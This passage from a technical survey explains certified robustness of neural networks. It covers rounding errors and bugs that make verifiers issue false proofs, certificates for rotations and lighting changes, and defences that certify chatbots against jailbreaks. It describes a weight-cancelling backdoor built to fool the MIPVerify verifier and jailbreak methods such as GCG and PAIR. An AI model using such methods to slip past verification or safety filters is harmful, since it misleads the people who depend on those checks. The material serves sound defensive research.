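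## When the verifier is wrong

A certificate can be a valid proof about the wrong set of images, but it can also be false because of rounding errors, which most of the proofs ignore, or bugs in the verifier. Either can violate the first of the three conditions for trusting a certified score, that the bound is sound as computed.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps about 16 significant digits in double precision and about 7 in single precision, and they round after each operation. In double precision, 10²⁰ + 1 rounds to 10²⁰, so adding 10²⁰, 1 and −10²⁰ in that order gives 0. Adding 10²⁰, −10²⁰ and 1 in that order gives the correct answer, 1.

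A unit in a network may add up thousands of products, in an order that depends on the software and hardware. The same weights therefore give slightly different scores on different machines, and these scores rarely match those in the proof exactly. In an ordinary network the differences are tiny, so they change the answer only when two labels have almost equal scores.

### Rounding errors that flip a certified answer

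Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for such near-ties in networks that a verifier had certified. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns the question into a set of linear constraints with an on-off variable for each ReLU unit that might switch, and passes it to a commercial solver called Gurobi. They trained small networks against PGD attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and chose 32 certified test images from each dataset. For each image they took three steps:

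1. They dimmed the image until it was on the edge of certification. MIPVerify certified the dimmed image, but not a copy that was darker by less than a ten-millionth of the original brightness.
2. They used MIPVerify to find the image in the ball with the lowest margin, which was barely above zero.
3. They made random changes of at most 0.0000002 per pixel and kept those that lowered the margin, until the network gave a wrong label or 1,000 rounds had passed.

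They repeated the third step for five ways of computing the network's convolution layers, two on a CPU and three on a GPU. In 82 of the 320 combinations, they found a misclassified image inside a ball that MIPVerify had certified. The fastest method, which also has the largest rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

These failures are real, but Jia and Rinard chose images whose worst margin was almost exactly zero. Few ordinary test images have a margin so close to zero, so this kind of rounding probably has little effect on a published certified accuracy. It matters more if an attacker can choose the input.

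Looser verifiers avoid some of these errors by accident. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the dimmed copies, because its bounds were too pessimistic to certify images that were only barely robust. Jia and Rinard got around this by building a network for which CROWN's bounds are nearly exact. One unit in it never switches on in real arithmetic, though its input comes right up to zero, and the competing label has a constant score of 0.0000001. CROWN proved that the unit stays off, but rounding errors can push its output above the competing score and change the label. Jia and Rinard found inputs that caused this for all five ways of computing the network.

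### A network that hides half its behaviour

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, produced much larger errors by exploiting rounding inside the verifier. Their network has one input x between 0 and 1, and its answer depends on a unit that computes

ReLU(ω × B − ω + 1)

Here ω is at least 2⁵⁴, and B is 1 when x is at most ½ and falls below 1 after that. In exact arithmetic, the unit outputs 1 for every x up to ½ and 0 almost everywhere else, so the network gives one label to the lower half of the range and another to the upper half. A program that adds the 1 last computes this correctly, but if a solver adds the 1 to −ω first, the 1 is lost to rounding and the unit seems to output 0 everywhere.

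Zombori and colleagues asked MIPVerify whether any input in the whole range gets a different label from x = 0.75. Half of the range does, but in tests of 8,500 settings of the network with three solvers, MIPVerify reported every time that no such input exists.

Weights this large are easy to spot, so they spread ω over several layers, which brings the typical weight down to about 6.5 with 20 layers or 2.1 with 50. The disguised networks fooled MIPVerify with all three solvers whenever ω was above 2⁵⁴, and in at least 92% of cases when it was exactly 2⁵⁴. An attacker can also attach such a network to a normal classifier as a backdoor. In their MNIST example, the trigger is a top-left pixel brighter than 0.05, which never occurs in the dataset, and the verifier misses the backdoor.

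Their defence is to change all the weights very slightly before verification. This probably works because the two huge terms then no longer cancel, so the hidden switch stops working. But they expect other numerical attacks to be possible. Both attacks would be a serious problem for a regulator or company that uses a verifier to approve networks from outside developers.

### Ordinary bugs

Verifiers have also produced false proofs without anyone trying to exploit them. In the 2023 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural-network verifiers, Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a set about vision transformers (image networks with the same basic design as language models). The organizers later found that these proofs were unsound because of issues with an external solver. No other entrant had found a counterexample to any of the problems, so comparing the tools' answers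 couldn't expose the error.

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built a test that doesn't depend on such comparisons. They trained small networks to give a wrong answer at one chosen point in the ball and right answers at all the points that PGD could find. They kept a planted point only if PGD, with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and AutoAttack both failed to find it. This left 206 problems across 26 networks. Each problem has a counterexample, so any proof of robustness must be false.

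| Verifier | False proofs | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Two networks with average pooling | Error in a shared library, since fixed |
| NeuralSAT | The same two networks | The same error, since fixed |
| Marabou, 2023 version | One network with tanh units, two vision transformers | Unknown; its developers suspect the link to Gurobi |
| Marabou, 2024 version | None, but it could not run the transformers | |
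| PyRAT | None, but it could not run the transformers | |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both use the library auto_LiRPA to compute bounds. Average pooling replaces each small window of values with its mean, and the library's code assumed that the window always moves by its own width. When it moved by a different amount, the library returned wrong bounds without a warning. Marabou's errors were more extensive, with false proofs for 29 of the 30 problems on its three affected networks.

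A verifier that passes this test may still have serious bugs. Zhou and colleagues deliberately added errors to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT that made the computed bounds too narrow. On the four networks they tried, the verifiers produced no false proofs until the errors shrank the bounds by 26% to 50%. Smaller errors went undetected because the verifiers were still too imprecise to "prove" anything within the time limit.

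VNN-COMP has since adopted a version of the benchmark. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every problem in that version has a counterexample, so a verifier that claims a proof probably has a bug. Zhou and colleagues had mixed ordinary problems into the original so that developers could not know in advance that a given problem had a counterexample.

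On the other problems, a false proof still goes unpenalized unless another tool exposes it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scoring system that awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. When tools disagree, the one reporting a violation must produce a valid counterexample. Under these rules, reporting a doubtful proof raises a tool's expected score if the chance of exposure is below one in sixteen. One entrant, SobolBox, reports proofs based on sampled inputs, and its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound".

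Even a counterexample can be ambiguous because of rounding. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that exceeded the limits by up to a small tolerance, so in principle one tool could correctly prove a property while another got credit for a counterexample to it. In 2026 the organizers required the input to lie exactly within the limits and recalculated the network's output with a fixed software version. They acknowledge that this output is also rounded, so a different implementation could give a different verdict on borderline cases.

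### Why errors matter more for a training target

An engineer who trains hundreds of networks and keeps the one with the highest certified accuracy is selecting for anything that raises the score, including verifier errors. Suppose one configuration in a hundred triggers a bug that greatly inflates its score. Checking a single network has a 1% chance of triggering the bug, but a search of 300 independent configurations has a 95% chance of triggering it at least once, and the engineer will probably keep a network that did.

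Gradient descent could exploit a verifier bug within a single training run. If the bounds are too narrow for one kind of layer, the verified loss penalizes sensitivity less in that layer than in others. Training would then tend to move sensitivity there, lowering the loss without making the network more robust. A verified loss below log 2 would no longer certify robustness, because it could be lower than the true worst-case loss.

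Zhou and colleagues also ran the verifiers on 260 ordinary problems with no planted counterexample. With its usual strategy of splitting on units, α,β-CROWN certified 75% of the problems for average-pooling networks, the architecture affected by the bug, and at most 55% for any other architecture. PyRAT and both versions of Marabou certified none of the average-pooling problems. The 2023 version of Marabou certified 100% of the problems for transformers, where it was also unsound, while α,β-CROWN certified none. An engineer who chose an architecture by certified accuracy could easily have picked one because of a verifier's bug. But when α,β-CROWN split the input range instead, it certified a slightly higher share of problems for a fully connected architecture than for average pooling. Some of the suspect certificates may also be true, since these problems had no planted counterexamples.

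No search or training run in this study, or in those by Jia and Rinard and by Zombori and colleagues, settled on a verifier's error without a deliberate attacker. The concern that selection could favor such errors is therefore an argument rather than an observed result, though false proofs do occur by accident, as in 2023. The argument is much stronger for bugs than for rounding errors, which barely change the loss in ordinary networks and give gradient descent no useful slope to follow. The network that fooled MIPVerify needs two enormous terms that cancel almost perfectly, which training is very unlikely to produce by chance.

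### Remedies and their costs

Jia and Rinard argue that verifying a slightly larger radius than the one claimed, such as 0.1 for a claim of 0.09999, does not solve the rounding problem. Nothing guarantees that the rounding error is smaller than the gap between the two radii, and a network's designer can make the error much larger.

Outward rounding gives an actual guarantee. The verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that each interval still contains the exact result. It must also allow for rounding when the network runs. If a computer adds n numbers in any order, the error is at most about

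(n − 1) × u × the sum of their absolute values

where u is about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision and 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision. For Zombori and colleagues' unit with ω = 2⁵⁴, the allowance is about 8, far more than the 1 that the verifier lost. With this allowance, a verifier could not have proved that the unit is always off, so the false certificate would disappear.

Allowing for rounding error loosens the bounds. For a unit that adds 1,000 single-precision terms with absolute values totalling 100, the allowance is about 0.006, and later layers can magnify it. The allowance also depends on how the software computes the network. Some fast convolution methods add different numbers, and some chips use fewer digits, so a certificate for one implementation may not hold for another. Jia and Rinard recommend stating which implementations a verifier's results cover. PyRAT's developers, for example,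 claim floating-point soundness when it runs on a CPU, but they also use GPUs for large networks.

Exact arithmetic would avoid these allowances, but Jia and Rinard doubt that it would be fast enough for the many operations in a network. Its results would also apply only to a network that runs in exact arithmetic, and they knew of no deep-learning library that supports it.

Bugs need a different remedy: the verifier writes out its proof, and a second, much simpler program checks it. For the linear steps, the proof can be a short list of multipliers. In network A from the section on interval bounds, the margin is 2x₂ when both units are on, and x₂ is at least 0.08. A counterexample would need 2x₂ ≤ 0, but multiplying x₂ ≥ 0.08 by 2 gives 2x₂ ≥ 0.16. The checker needs only the multiplier 2 and some arithmetic, even if the search that found the multiplier was complicated. A full proof needs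 such a list for every case the verifier split off, and the checker must confirm that the cases cover the whole ball.

Since each split can double the number of cases, these proofs can become very long. The checker must also avoid its own rounding errors, and a proof about the real-number network doesn't guarantee anything about the deployed one. Zhou and colleagues add that the existing proof-producing method works with only one particular verifier, so it can't be used to test most others.

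A third approach is to make the deployed network match the one in the proof. If every weight is a multiple of one fixed step and every unit's output is a multiple of another, then every exact sum is a multiple of the product of the two steps. As long as the rounding error in a computed sum is always less than half of that product, rounding the sum to the nearest multiple recovers the exact value. This removes the discrepancy, but Jia and Rinard note that researchers have studied robust training for such networks much less than for ordinary ones.

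Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, show that certifying floating-point networks directly is possible in principle. They prove that for any robust classifier on floating-point inputs, there is a floating-point network that gives exactly the same answers and that interval analysis can prove robust. The theorem also holds for networks without ReLU or a similar function, because rounding makes them nonlinear. It shows only that such a network exists and gives no method for training one of practical size. It also assumes that the computer adds terms in a fixed order.

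Checks that need less compute can catch some errors during training. The verifier ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that each unit's value lies within its computed bounds. A value clearly outside them reveals an error, though samples may miss rare failures. Engineers can also compute the final certificates with a verifier that shares no code with the one they used for training. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT would have been a poor pair, because both relied on the same faulty library.

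## Certificates for rotations, lighting and other image changes

Shifting a photograph one pixel to the left is barely noticeable, but wherever a black pixel borders a white one, a pixel's value changes by the full range, so no useful norm ball contains the shifted copy. The shift has only two parameters, and a rotation has one. Weber (2023), in *Probabilistic Robustness Guarantees for Machine Learning Systems*, argues that norm-based guarantees fail here because these transformations have few parameters but change pixel values a lot. The remedy is to bound over the parameters, for instance by proving that the label stays right at every angle between −30° and 30°, however much the pixel values change.

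Whole-pixel shifts are easy to certify because a program can test every one. An image can be shifted by at most 8 pixels in 197 ways, counting no shift. Rotations are harder because there are infinitely many angles between any two that the program tests.

### Enclosing every rotated image

To fill a pixel of a rotated image, software works out where that point was in the original. The point usually falls between four pixels, so the software takes a weighted average of them, called bilinear interpolation. For a given image, the brightness of each pixel in the rotated version is therefore a curve that depends only on the angle.

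The simplest enclosure records each pixel's lowest and highest value over all the angles. But the resulting box also contains images that no rotation produces, such as one in which a pixel has its value for 0° and its neighbour has its value for 30°. In *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019) introduced DeepG, which bounds each pixel's value above and below by linear functions of the angle. The verifier can then use the fact that all the pixels depend on the same angle.

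They illustrate the method on one pixel of a handwritten digit, for angles from 0 to 0.785 radians (45°):

1. DeepG samples five angles. The pixel's brightness falls from 0.98 at 0.1 radians to 0.44 at 0.7. A linear program finds the closest line that stays below all five points, which is 1.07 − 0.90 × angle.
2. The line may still rise above the curve between the samples. DeepG computes a limit on how steep the difference between them can be, which bounds the violation within any short stretch of angles. It keeps splitting the worst stretch until it knows the largest violation to within a tolerance. Here the violation is 0.08 and the tolerance is 0.02.
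3. DeepG lowers the line by 0.10. The new line, 0.97 − 0.90 × angle, is provably below the curve at every angle.

A standard network verifier then tries to prove that every image between the lines gets the right label. To keep the lines tight, DeepG splits the range of angles into pieces and requires a proof for each.

Balunović and colleagues took 100 test images per dataset and discarded those the network misclassified. The table shows the share of the remaining images that they certified with DeepG and with intervals.

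| Data | Permitted changes | Parameters | Intervals | DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Rotation ±30° | 1 | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| MNIST | Shift ±2 pixels in each direction | 2 | 0.0% | 77.0% |
| MNIST | Scaling ±5%, rotation ±5°, contrast ±5%, brightness ±0.01 | 4 | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| MNIST | Shearing ±2%, rotation ±2°, scaling ±2%, contrast ±2%, brightness ±0.001 | 5 | 1.0% | 72.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation ±10° | 1 | 28.4% | 87.8% |
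| CIFAR-10 | Scaling ±1%, rotation ±1°, contrast ±1%, brightness ±0.001 | 4 | 0.0% | 54.4% |

The computation, not the network, turned out to have limited the result for digits to 87.8%. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) introduced Super-DeepG, which replaces DeepG's solver and step-by-step search with formulas that a graphics processor evaluates for all pixels at once. With the range cut into 6° pieces, Super-DeepG and DeepG each certified 86 of the first 100 test digits. With 1° pieces, both certified all 98 digits that the network classified correctly, but Super-DeepG took 0.40 seconds per digit and DeepG took 211 seconds on an ordinary processor.

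Another option is to tighten the enclosure rather than use finer pieces. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) does this with bent lines instead of straight ones. With 6° pieces, it certified 91 of the digits but took about 28 seconds for each.

Super-DeepG certified 65 of 100 CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 10°, while the network classified 74 of the 100 correctly. On Tiny ImageNet it certified 18 of 100 for rotations of up to 5°. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA want to verify networks that detect runways during landing, but so far their method covers only classifiers.

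### Smoothing over the parameter

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) adapts randomized smoothing to image transformations. For brightness, it adds one random number to the whole image instead of separate noise to each pixel. If an attacker brightens the image first, the two amounts add up, so the attack only shifts the noise along a single line. The usual formula then gives a radius in units of brightness. With a noise standard deviation of 0.3 and a vote share of 0.9, the smoothed classifier's prediction can't change for any brightness shift below 0.38.

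Blurring also adds up, because two Gaussian blurs in a row equal one wider blur. But a blur can only be positive, and Li and colleagues found that exponential noise, which is never negative, certifies a larger range than Gaussian noise. The worst-case argument for exponential noise gives a radius of

standard deviation × ln(1 ÷ (2 × (1 − p)))

where p is the vote share of the winning label. At p = 0.99 this is 3.9 standard deviations, compared with 2.3 for Gaussian noise.

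Rotations don't add up in this way. Rotating an image by 15° twice gives a slightly different result from rotating it by 30° once, because each rotation interpolates between pixels. For rotation and scaling, Li and colleagues therefore return to pixel noise. They rotate the image to each angle on a grid and use ordinary smoothing to find an ℓ2 radius around each rotated image within which the label is constant. They prove that the image at any angle in between is closer than that radius to one of the grid images.

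The proof needs an upper bound on this distance, called the interpolation error. The bound comes from measuring the distance at many intermediate angles and adding an allowance for how much it could change between them. This step doesn't use the classifier, so the intermediate angles can be closely spaced. On CIFAR-10, bounding the error for 556 rotations, with 200 intermediate angles in each gap, took under 2 seconds.

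The table gives certified accuracy on 500 test images, at 99.9% confidence. The percentages are out of all 500 images, including misclassified ones, so they are not directly comparable with DeepG's percentages above.

| Permitted changes | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 98.2% (±50%) | 87.0% (±40%) | 70.0% (±40%) |
| Rotation | 97.4% (±50°) | 63.6% (±30°) | 30.4% (±30°) |
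| Scaling | 97.2% (±30%) | 58.8% (±30%) | 26.4% (±30%) |
| Rotation and brightness | 97.0% (±50°, ±20%) | 61.4% (±30°, ±20%) | 26.8% (±30°, ±20%) |

In the same comparison DeepG reached 10.6% on CIFAR-10 for rotations of up to 30°, and had no result on ImageNet.

Certified networks weren't always more robust, however. Under the strongest attacks that Li and colleagues tried, their smoothed ImageNet network kept 70.4% accuracy against brightness changes, compared with 18.4% for an ordinary network. Against scaling, it kept only 36.4%, compared with 49.8% for the ordinary network. Scaling has only one parameter, so an attacker can try almost every value, and 49.8% is probably close to the ordinary network's true worst-case accuracy. Smoothing therefore seems to have made the network less robust to scaling, even though it made a certificate possible.

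### Training for geometric certificates

Balunović and colleagues compared several training methods for digits shifted by up to 2 pixels, none of which trained on DeepG's own bound. DeepG certified 12.0% of images for an ordinary network and 46.5% for one trained on randomly shifted digits. Adding PGD attacks in a norm ball to the random shifts raised this to 77.0%, because the verifier treats the gap between DeepG's lower and upper linear bounds on each pixel much like pixel noise. Training with interval-style bounds and random shifts raised the certified share to 66.0%.

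Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) trained on a geometric bound. Their verifier was 60 to 42,600 times faster than earlier ones, fast enough to run during training. They reported the best deterministic certified accuracy at the time, along with high accuracy on unaltered images.

Super-DeepG makes that gain look smaller. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10°, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues compared two networks with the same architecture. The one trained on the geometric bound classified 80.5% of unaltered images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 63%. The other, trained without that bound, classified 74% correctly. Yang's verifier could certify at most 23% of images for this second network, but Super-DeepG certified 65%. The 65% comes from only 100 images and has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so the two networks are about equally certifiable with a good enough verifier.

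As with interval training, much of the benefit was that the network became easy for one particular verifier to analyse. This can make verification much faster. Yang's verifier took 0.002 seconds per digit on a network trained for it, compared with 0.17 seconds for Super-DeepG at the same certified accuracy.

### How many changes fit in one certificate

Separate certificates for rotation and brightness don't guarantee that a network can handle both changes at once. A network may classify an image correctly at every angle in normal light and at every brightness when the image is upright, yet fail when it is both tilted and dark. Ruling out such failures requires a certificate that covers both changes together.

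For methods that split the range, the work grows exponentially with the number of parameters. A range of ±30° in 1° pieces needs 60 proofs. Five parameters with 60 pieces each need 60⁵ proofs, or about 780 million, which would take two months per image at Super-DeepG's speed on rotated digits. The usual solution is to shrink the ranges. DeepG certified digits for rotations of up to 30° alone, but only up to 2° when it also allowed four other changes.

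Smoothing over parameters avoids the grid but can certify only a limited combined change. Suppose that d parameters each get independent Gaussian noise and may each change by one standard deviation. If they all do, the combined distance is √d standard deviations. With 100,000 noisy copies, smoothing can certify a distance of at most about 3.8 standard deviations, so it cannot cover more than 14 such parameters.

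Smoothing can handle a few parameters at once. Li and colleagues proved that blur, shift, contrast and brightness together still have the property that makes smoothing work, and certified 32.8% of ImageNet photographs against all four. The ranges were narrower than in their tests of single changes. For example, shifts were limited to 10 pixels, compared with 100 when tested alone.

### Letting a generator define the changes

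Some image changes, such as fog or different lighting in a room, are hard to describe with a formula. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learned such changes from pairs of images, one original and one changed. They trained a generator g that takes an original image x and a latent code z (a list of numbers) and outputs a changed image. The permitted changes are all the images g(x, z) for which z lies within a fixed distance of zero.

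This turns the problem back into one about a norm ball. If the generator and classifier are treated as a single network with input z, randomized smoothing gives a certified radius in the latent space. Wong and Kolter did this for 12 kinds of image corruption on CIFAR-10, such as fog and blur, and for 1,000 scenes photographed under 25 lighting conditions.

The proof covers only images the generator can produce, which may not include the real foggy photograph. Wong and Kolter measured how far each real corrupted image was from the nearest image in the learned set, and found an average error of 0.005 on CIFAR-10. If this is the mean squared error with pixels between 0 and 1, pixel values typically differ by 0.07, or 18 brightness steps out of 255. That would be more than twice the standard norm-ball radius of 8 steps, so a certificate of that radius around the generated image wouldn't cover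 the real one.

Their largest radius was the 75th percentile of the codes for real corruptions, so a quarter of the codes fall outside the ball. They proved that a generator that trains well enough has a small error on a given pair, but its error on new images has to be measured. The specification therefore includes a trained model whose accuracy on new images is unproven.

When a generator defines the permitted image changes, certified accuracy can also rise without the classifier becoming more robust. If the generator ignored z and always returned the original image, the set of permitted changes would shrink to that image, and every correctly classified image would get a certificate at any radius. Less extreme failures, such as a generator that produces only light fog, would also inflate certified accuracy. Wong and Kolter avoid this by training the generator first and measuring its error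 separately, but training both networks to raise certified accuracy would reward a weak generator.

A generator can also produce images that no longer show the object. The certificate would then require the classifier to keep a label that people would change, as with the altered digits in large norm balls.

Training on the learned sets improved accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, when an attacker searched the latent space at the largest radius, a network trained on the corrupted images had 17.8% accuracy, one trained on random samples from the generator had 43.4%, and one trained on attacks through the generator had 55.6%. Accuracy on ordinary corrupted images also rose, from 87.7% to 90.3%. On the lighting task, labeling the materials in a scene, the same kind of training raised accuracy under attack from 27.1% to 35.4% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 45.2% to 41.7%.

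### Changes that nobody listed

None of these certificates covers a kind of change missing from its specification. A learned set comes closest, since the generator can blend fog into blur and so covers mixtures that nobody described. Wong and Kolter also tested three kinds of corruption left out of training. The network trained on attacks through the generator classified 89.9% of those images correctly, compared with 68.1% for an ordinary network, but this is a test result without a proof.

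Li and colleagues certified digits against rotation, brightness changes and a small ℓ2 change together, to allow for attackers who don't perform a transformation exactly. The ℓ2 radius was 0.05, which, spread evenly over a digit's 784 pixels, changes each pixel by less than half a brightness step.

Even the image changes a certificate covers are simplified models of real ones. The rotation certificates cover a stored image that software has rotated with bilinear interpolation. Tilting a camera by 10° produces a new photograph with different noise and edges, and that photograph may lie outside the certified set.

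## Certificates against edits to a language model's prompt

A word can't change by a tiny amount the way a pixel's brightness can, so a certificate for text has to be defined for specific edits, such as swapping words for synonyms or adding up to 20 words to the end of the prompt.

### Interval bounds over synonyms

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) trained networks to tell positive film reviews from negative ones even if an attacker replaces any number of words with similar ones. Each word had up to eight substitutes, chosen using word vectors that keep opposites far apart. The median review had 10³¹ permitted versions, far too many to test.

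The networks represent each word as a list of numbers, called a word vector. For each word, Jia and colleagues computed the smallest box containing the vectors of all its permitted substitutes, then applied the interval rules starting from that box. Some language networks also multiply units together, which needs a new rule. The largest and smallest products of two intervals occur at their endpoints, so the rule computes the four endpoint products and keeps the largest and smallest. The training loss was a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the verified loss, as in the image networks of Gowal and colleagues.

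The table shows results for one type of network on 1,000 test reviews. The attack was a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combined and altered the most promising substitutions.

| Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary, with randomly substituted copies added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The interval-trained network's true worst-case accuracy on these reviews is therefore between 74.2% and 75.0%. Its accuracy on unaltered reviews was 81%, compared with 89% after ordinary training. Computing the 1,000 certificates took 5 seconds, while the attack took over three hours.

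As with images, the bound became tight because training adapted the network to it. Jia and colleagues added a layer that learns to rearrange the word vectors so that each word's substitutes fit tightly in a box. Without it, they could certify at most 52.2% of the reviews in their development set. Giving similar words the same vector would not have worked, because chains of near-synonyms would have merged 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary into one group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

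*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applied the same approach to character swaps as well as synonyms. The approach has not scaled well. When *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried interval bounds on BERT, a much deeper network, the intervals grew so wide that they certified nothing. The certificates also don't cover inserted or deleted words, which matters for chatbots because someone seeking a harmful answer has no reason to limit their edits to synonyms.

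### Deleting tokens and checking what remains

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to comply anyway. One automated attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds a string of seemingly random tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of a request and adjusts it until the model complies. The string can be longer than the request itself, so the attack isn't limited to small or invisible changes.

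Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, proposed a defence called erase-and-check. It uses a safety filter, which is a separate model that labels prompts as harmful or safe. To protect against added strings of up to d tokens, it works as follows:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter on the rest. Repeat with the last two tokens deleted, then three, and so on up to d.
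3. Flag the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

Suppose the filter flags a harmful request, and an attacker appends 15 tokens to it. One of the versions that the procedure checks has exactly those 15 tokens deleted, which leaves the original request. The filter flags that version, so the procedure flags the altered prompt. The same holds for any appended string of up to d tokens. The procedure therefore catches at least as large a share of altered harmful prompts as the filter catches of unaltered ones.

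This makes certified accuracy on harmful prompts easy to measure, because it requires no attack. With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, certified accuracy was 92% on 520 harmful requests from a collection called AdvBench. Kumar and colleagues also fine-tuned a much smaller classifier, DistilBERT, on 400 of those requests, and it flagged all of the remaining 120. The DistilBERT filter alone had no certified protection, and GCG strings of only 12 tokens got every harmful prompt past it.

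The guarantee is one-sided. A filter that flags everything has a certified accuracy of 100%, much like the constant classifier that is stable on every image. False alarms on safe prompts therefore have to be measured separately, and they depend on how many versions the procedure checks. For a prompt of 40 tokens, the counts are:

| Tokens the attacker may add | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 at the end | 21 |
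| One block of up to 20, anywhere | 611 |
| Up to 6, scattered anywhere | 4.6 million |

If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 21 checks would flag about 2% of safe prompts and 611 checks would flag 46%. But the checked versions of a prompt are very similar, so the errors tend to occur together. When checking for an added string of up to 20 tokens at the end of the prompt, the procedure correctly passed 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. When checking for one added block anywhere in the prompt, DistilBERT still passed 98.3% with up to 30 tokens deleted, but Llama 2's pass rate fell quickly as the limit rose, and Kumar and colleagues stopped at 12. DistilBERT probably did better because they had trained it to label fragments of safe prompts as safe. Checking for scattered tokens was still slow. DistilBERT took 28 seconds per prompt to check all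 deletions of up to six tokens, even though the test prompts were short.

Some false alarms are unavoidable even with a perfect filter. Deleting the last word of "How do I build a bomb shelter" leaves a request that the filter should flag, so the procedure flags the harmless question too. The certificate requires this because adding "shelter" to the harmful request is a permitted change. This is the same problem as the digits that turned into other digits inside a norm ball. Training the filter to pass fragments of safe prompts could reduce these false alarms, but only by teaching it to pass some harmful requests. Kumar and colleagues generated their safe prompts with ChatGPT, so their test set may include few questions like the one about the bomb shelter.

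### Voting on scrambled prompts

Erase-and-check certifies a filter's verdict on a prompt. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) instead aims to protect the chatbot's answer, using a method modelled on randomized smoothing. It makes N copies of the prompt, replaces a share q of the characters in each, chosen at random, and runs the chatbot on every copy. A separate judge decides which answers are harmful. SmoothLLM takes the majority verdict and returns one of the answers that agrees with it.

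SmoothLLM works well against GCG because GCG's strings are fragile. On the chatbot Vicuna, GCG succeeded 98% of the time without a defence and less than 1% of the time with SmoothLLM, when it replaced individual characters and used more than six copies. The defence was weaker against PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewords the request until the chatbot complies. It only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. The noise also makes models less accurate in ordinary use. Changing 5% of characters in each of 20 copies lowered Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning from 76.7% to 70.3%.

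Robey and colleagues derive a guarantee by assuming that each attack string is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails whenever at least k characters of the string change, and succeeds otherwise. Let α be the chance that one scrambled copy fails to produce a harmful answer. Under the assumption, this is the chance that the random replacements change at least k characters in the string, which is a matter of counting. The defence succeeds if at least half of the N copies fail, so its success probability is

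the sum, over t from N/2 to N, of C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t)

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. The formula is correct, but it is a different kind of guarantee from a certified radius for images. The radius of Cohen and colleagues holds for any classifier and any attack of the permitted size, whereas this result depends on an assumption about the attack.

In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) found that the assumption that an attack always fails after k or more character changes is false in practice. As they changed more characters, the success rate of attacks on Llama 2 and Vicuna fell smoothly and levelled off above zero. They therefore allow an attack to survive k or more changes with a probability of at most ε. The chance that the attack fails on a randomly edited copy of the prompt is then at least (1 − ε) times the chance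 that k or more changes land in the attack string.

In the SmoothLLM paper's example, a GCG attack on Llama 2 has a 100-character string in a 240-character prompt. On the fitted curve, the attack's success rate is below 5% after six changes to the string, so k = 6 and ε = 0.05. SmoothLLM changes 24 characters in each copy of the prompt, and the chance that at least six of them are in the string is 97.8%. So α is at least 0.95 × 0.978, or 0.929. With ten copies, the formula gives a defence success probability above 99.99%, compared with a target of 95%.

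This figure is too optimistic if some strings are much sturdier than others. ε is defined for a single string, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimated it from a success rate averaged over many attacks. If 5% of strings survive any amount of scrambling and the rest never do, the average is still 5%. Adding copies doesn't help against a sturdy string, because every copy votes the wrong way, so the defence succeeds on only about 95% of strings. An attacker would try to find the sturdy ones. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that their curves may not carry over to other attacks and models, and found that PAIR's success rate falls more slowly and stays higher than GCG's. Their result is better described as a forecast for known attacks than as a worst-case bound.

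### Training on the masks that the certificate uses

A certificate for text can avoid any assumption about the attack if the defense hides tokens instead of scrambling characters. If a random mask hides every token the attacker changed, the model receives the same input as it would have without the attack. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines this idea with training. Its method leaves the system's own instructions visible, keeps a random k of the n tokens in the user's message and hides the rest. The model refuses or complies under each of many masks, and the final decision is a majority vote.

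A normal language model does badly when most of its prompt is missing, so Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on masked prompts. The objective is

minimize over θ: the average over labelled prompts (x, y), values of k and random masks of −log P(y | masked copy of x)

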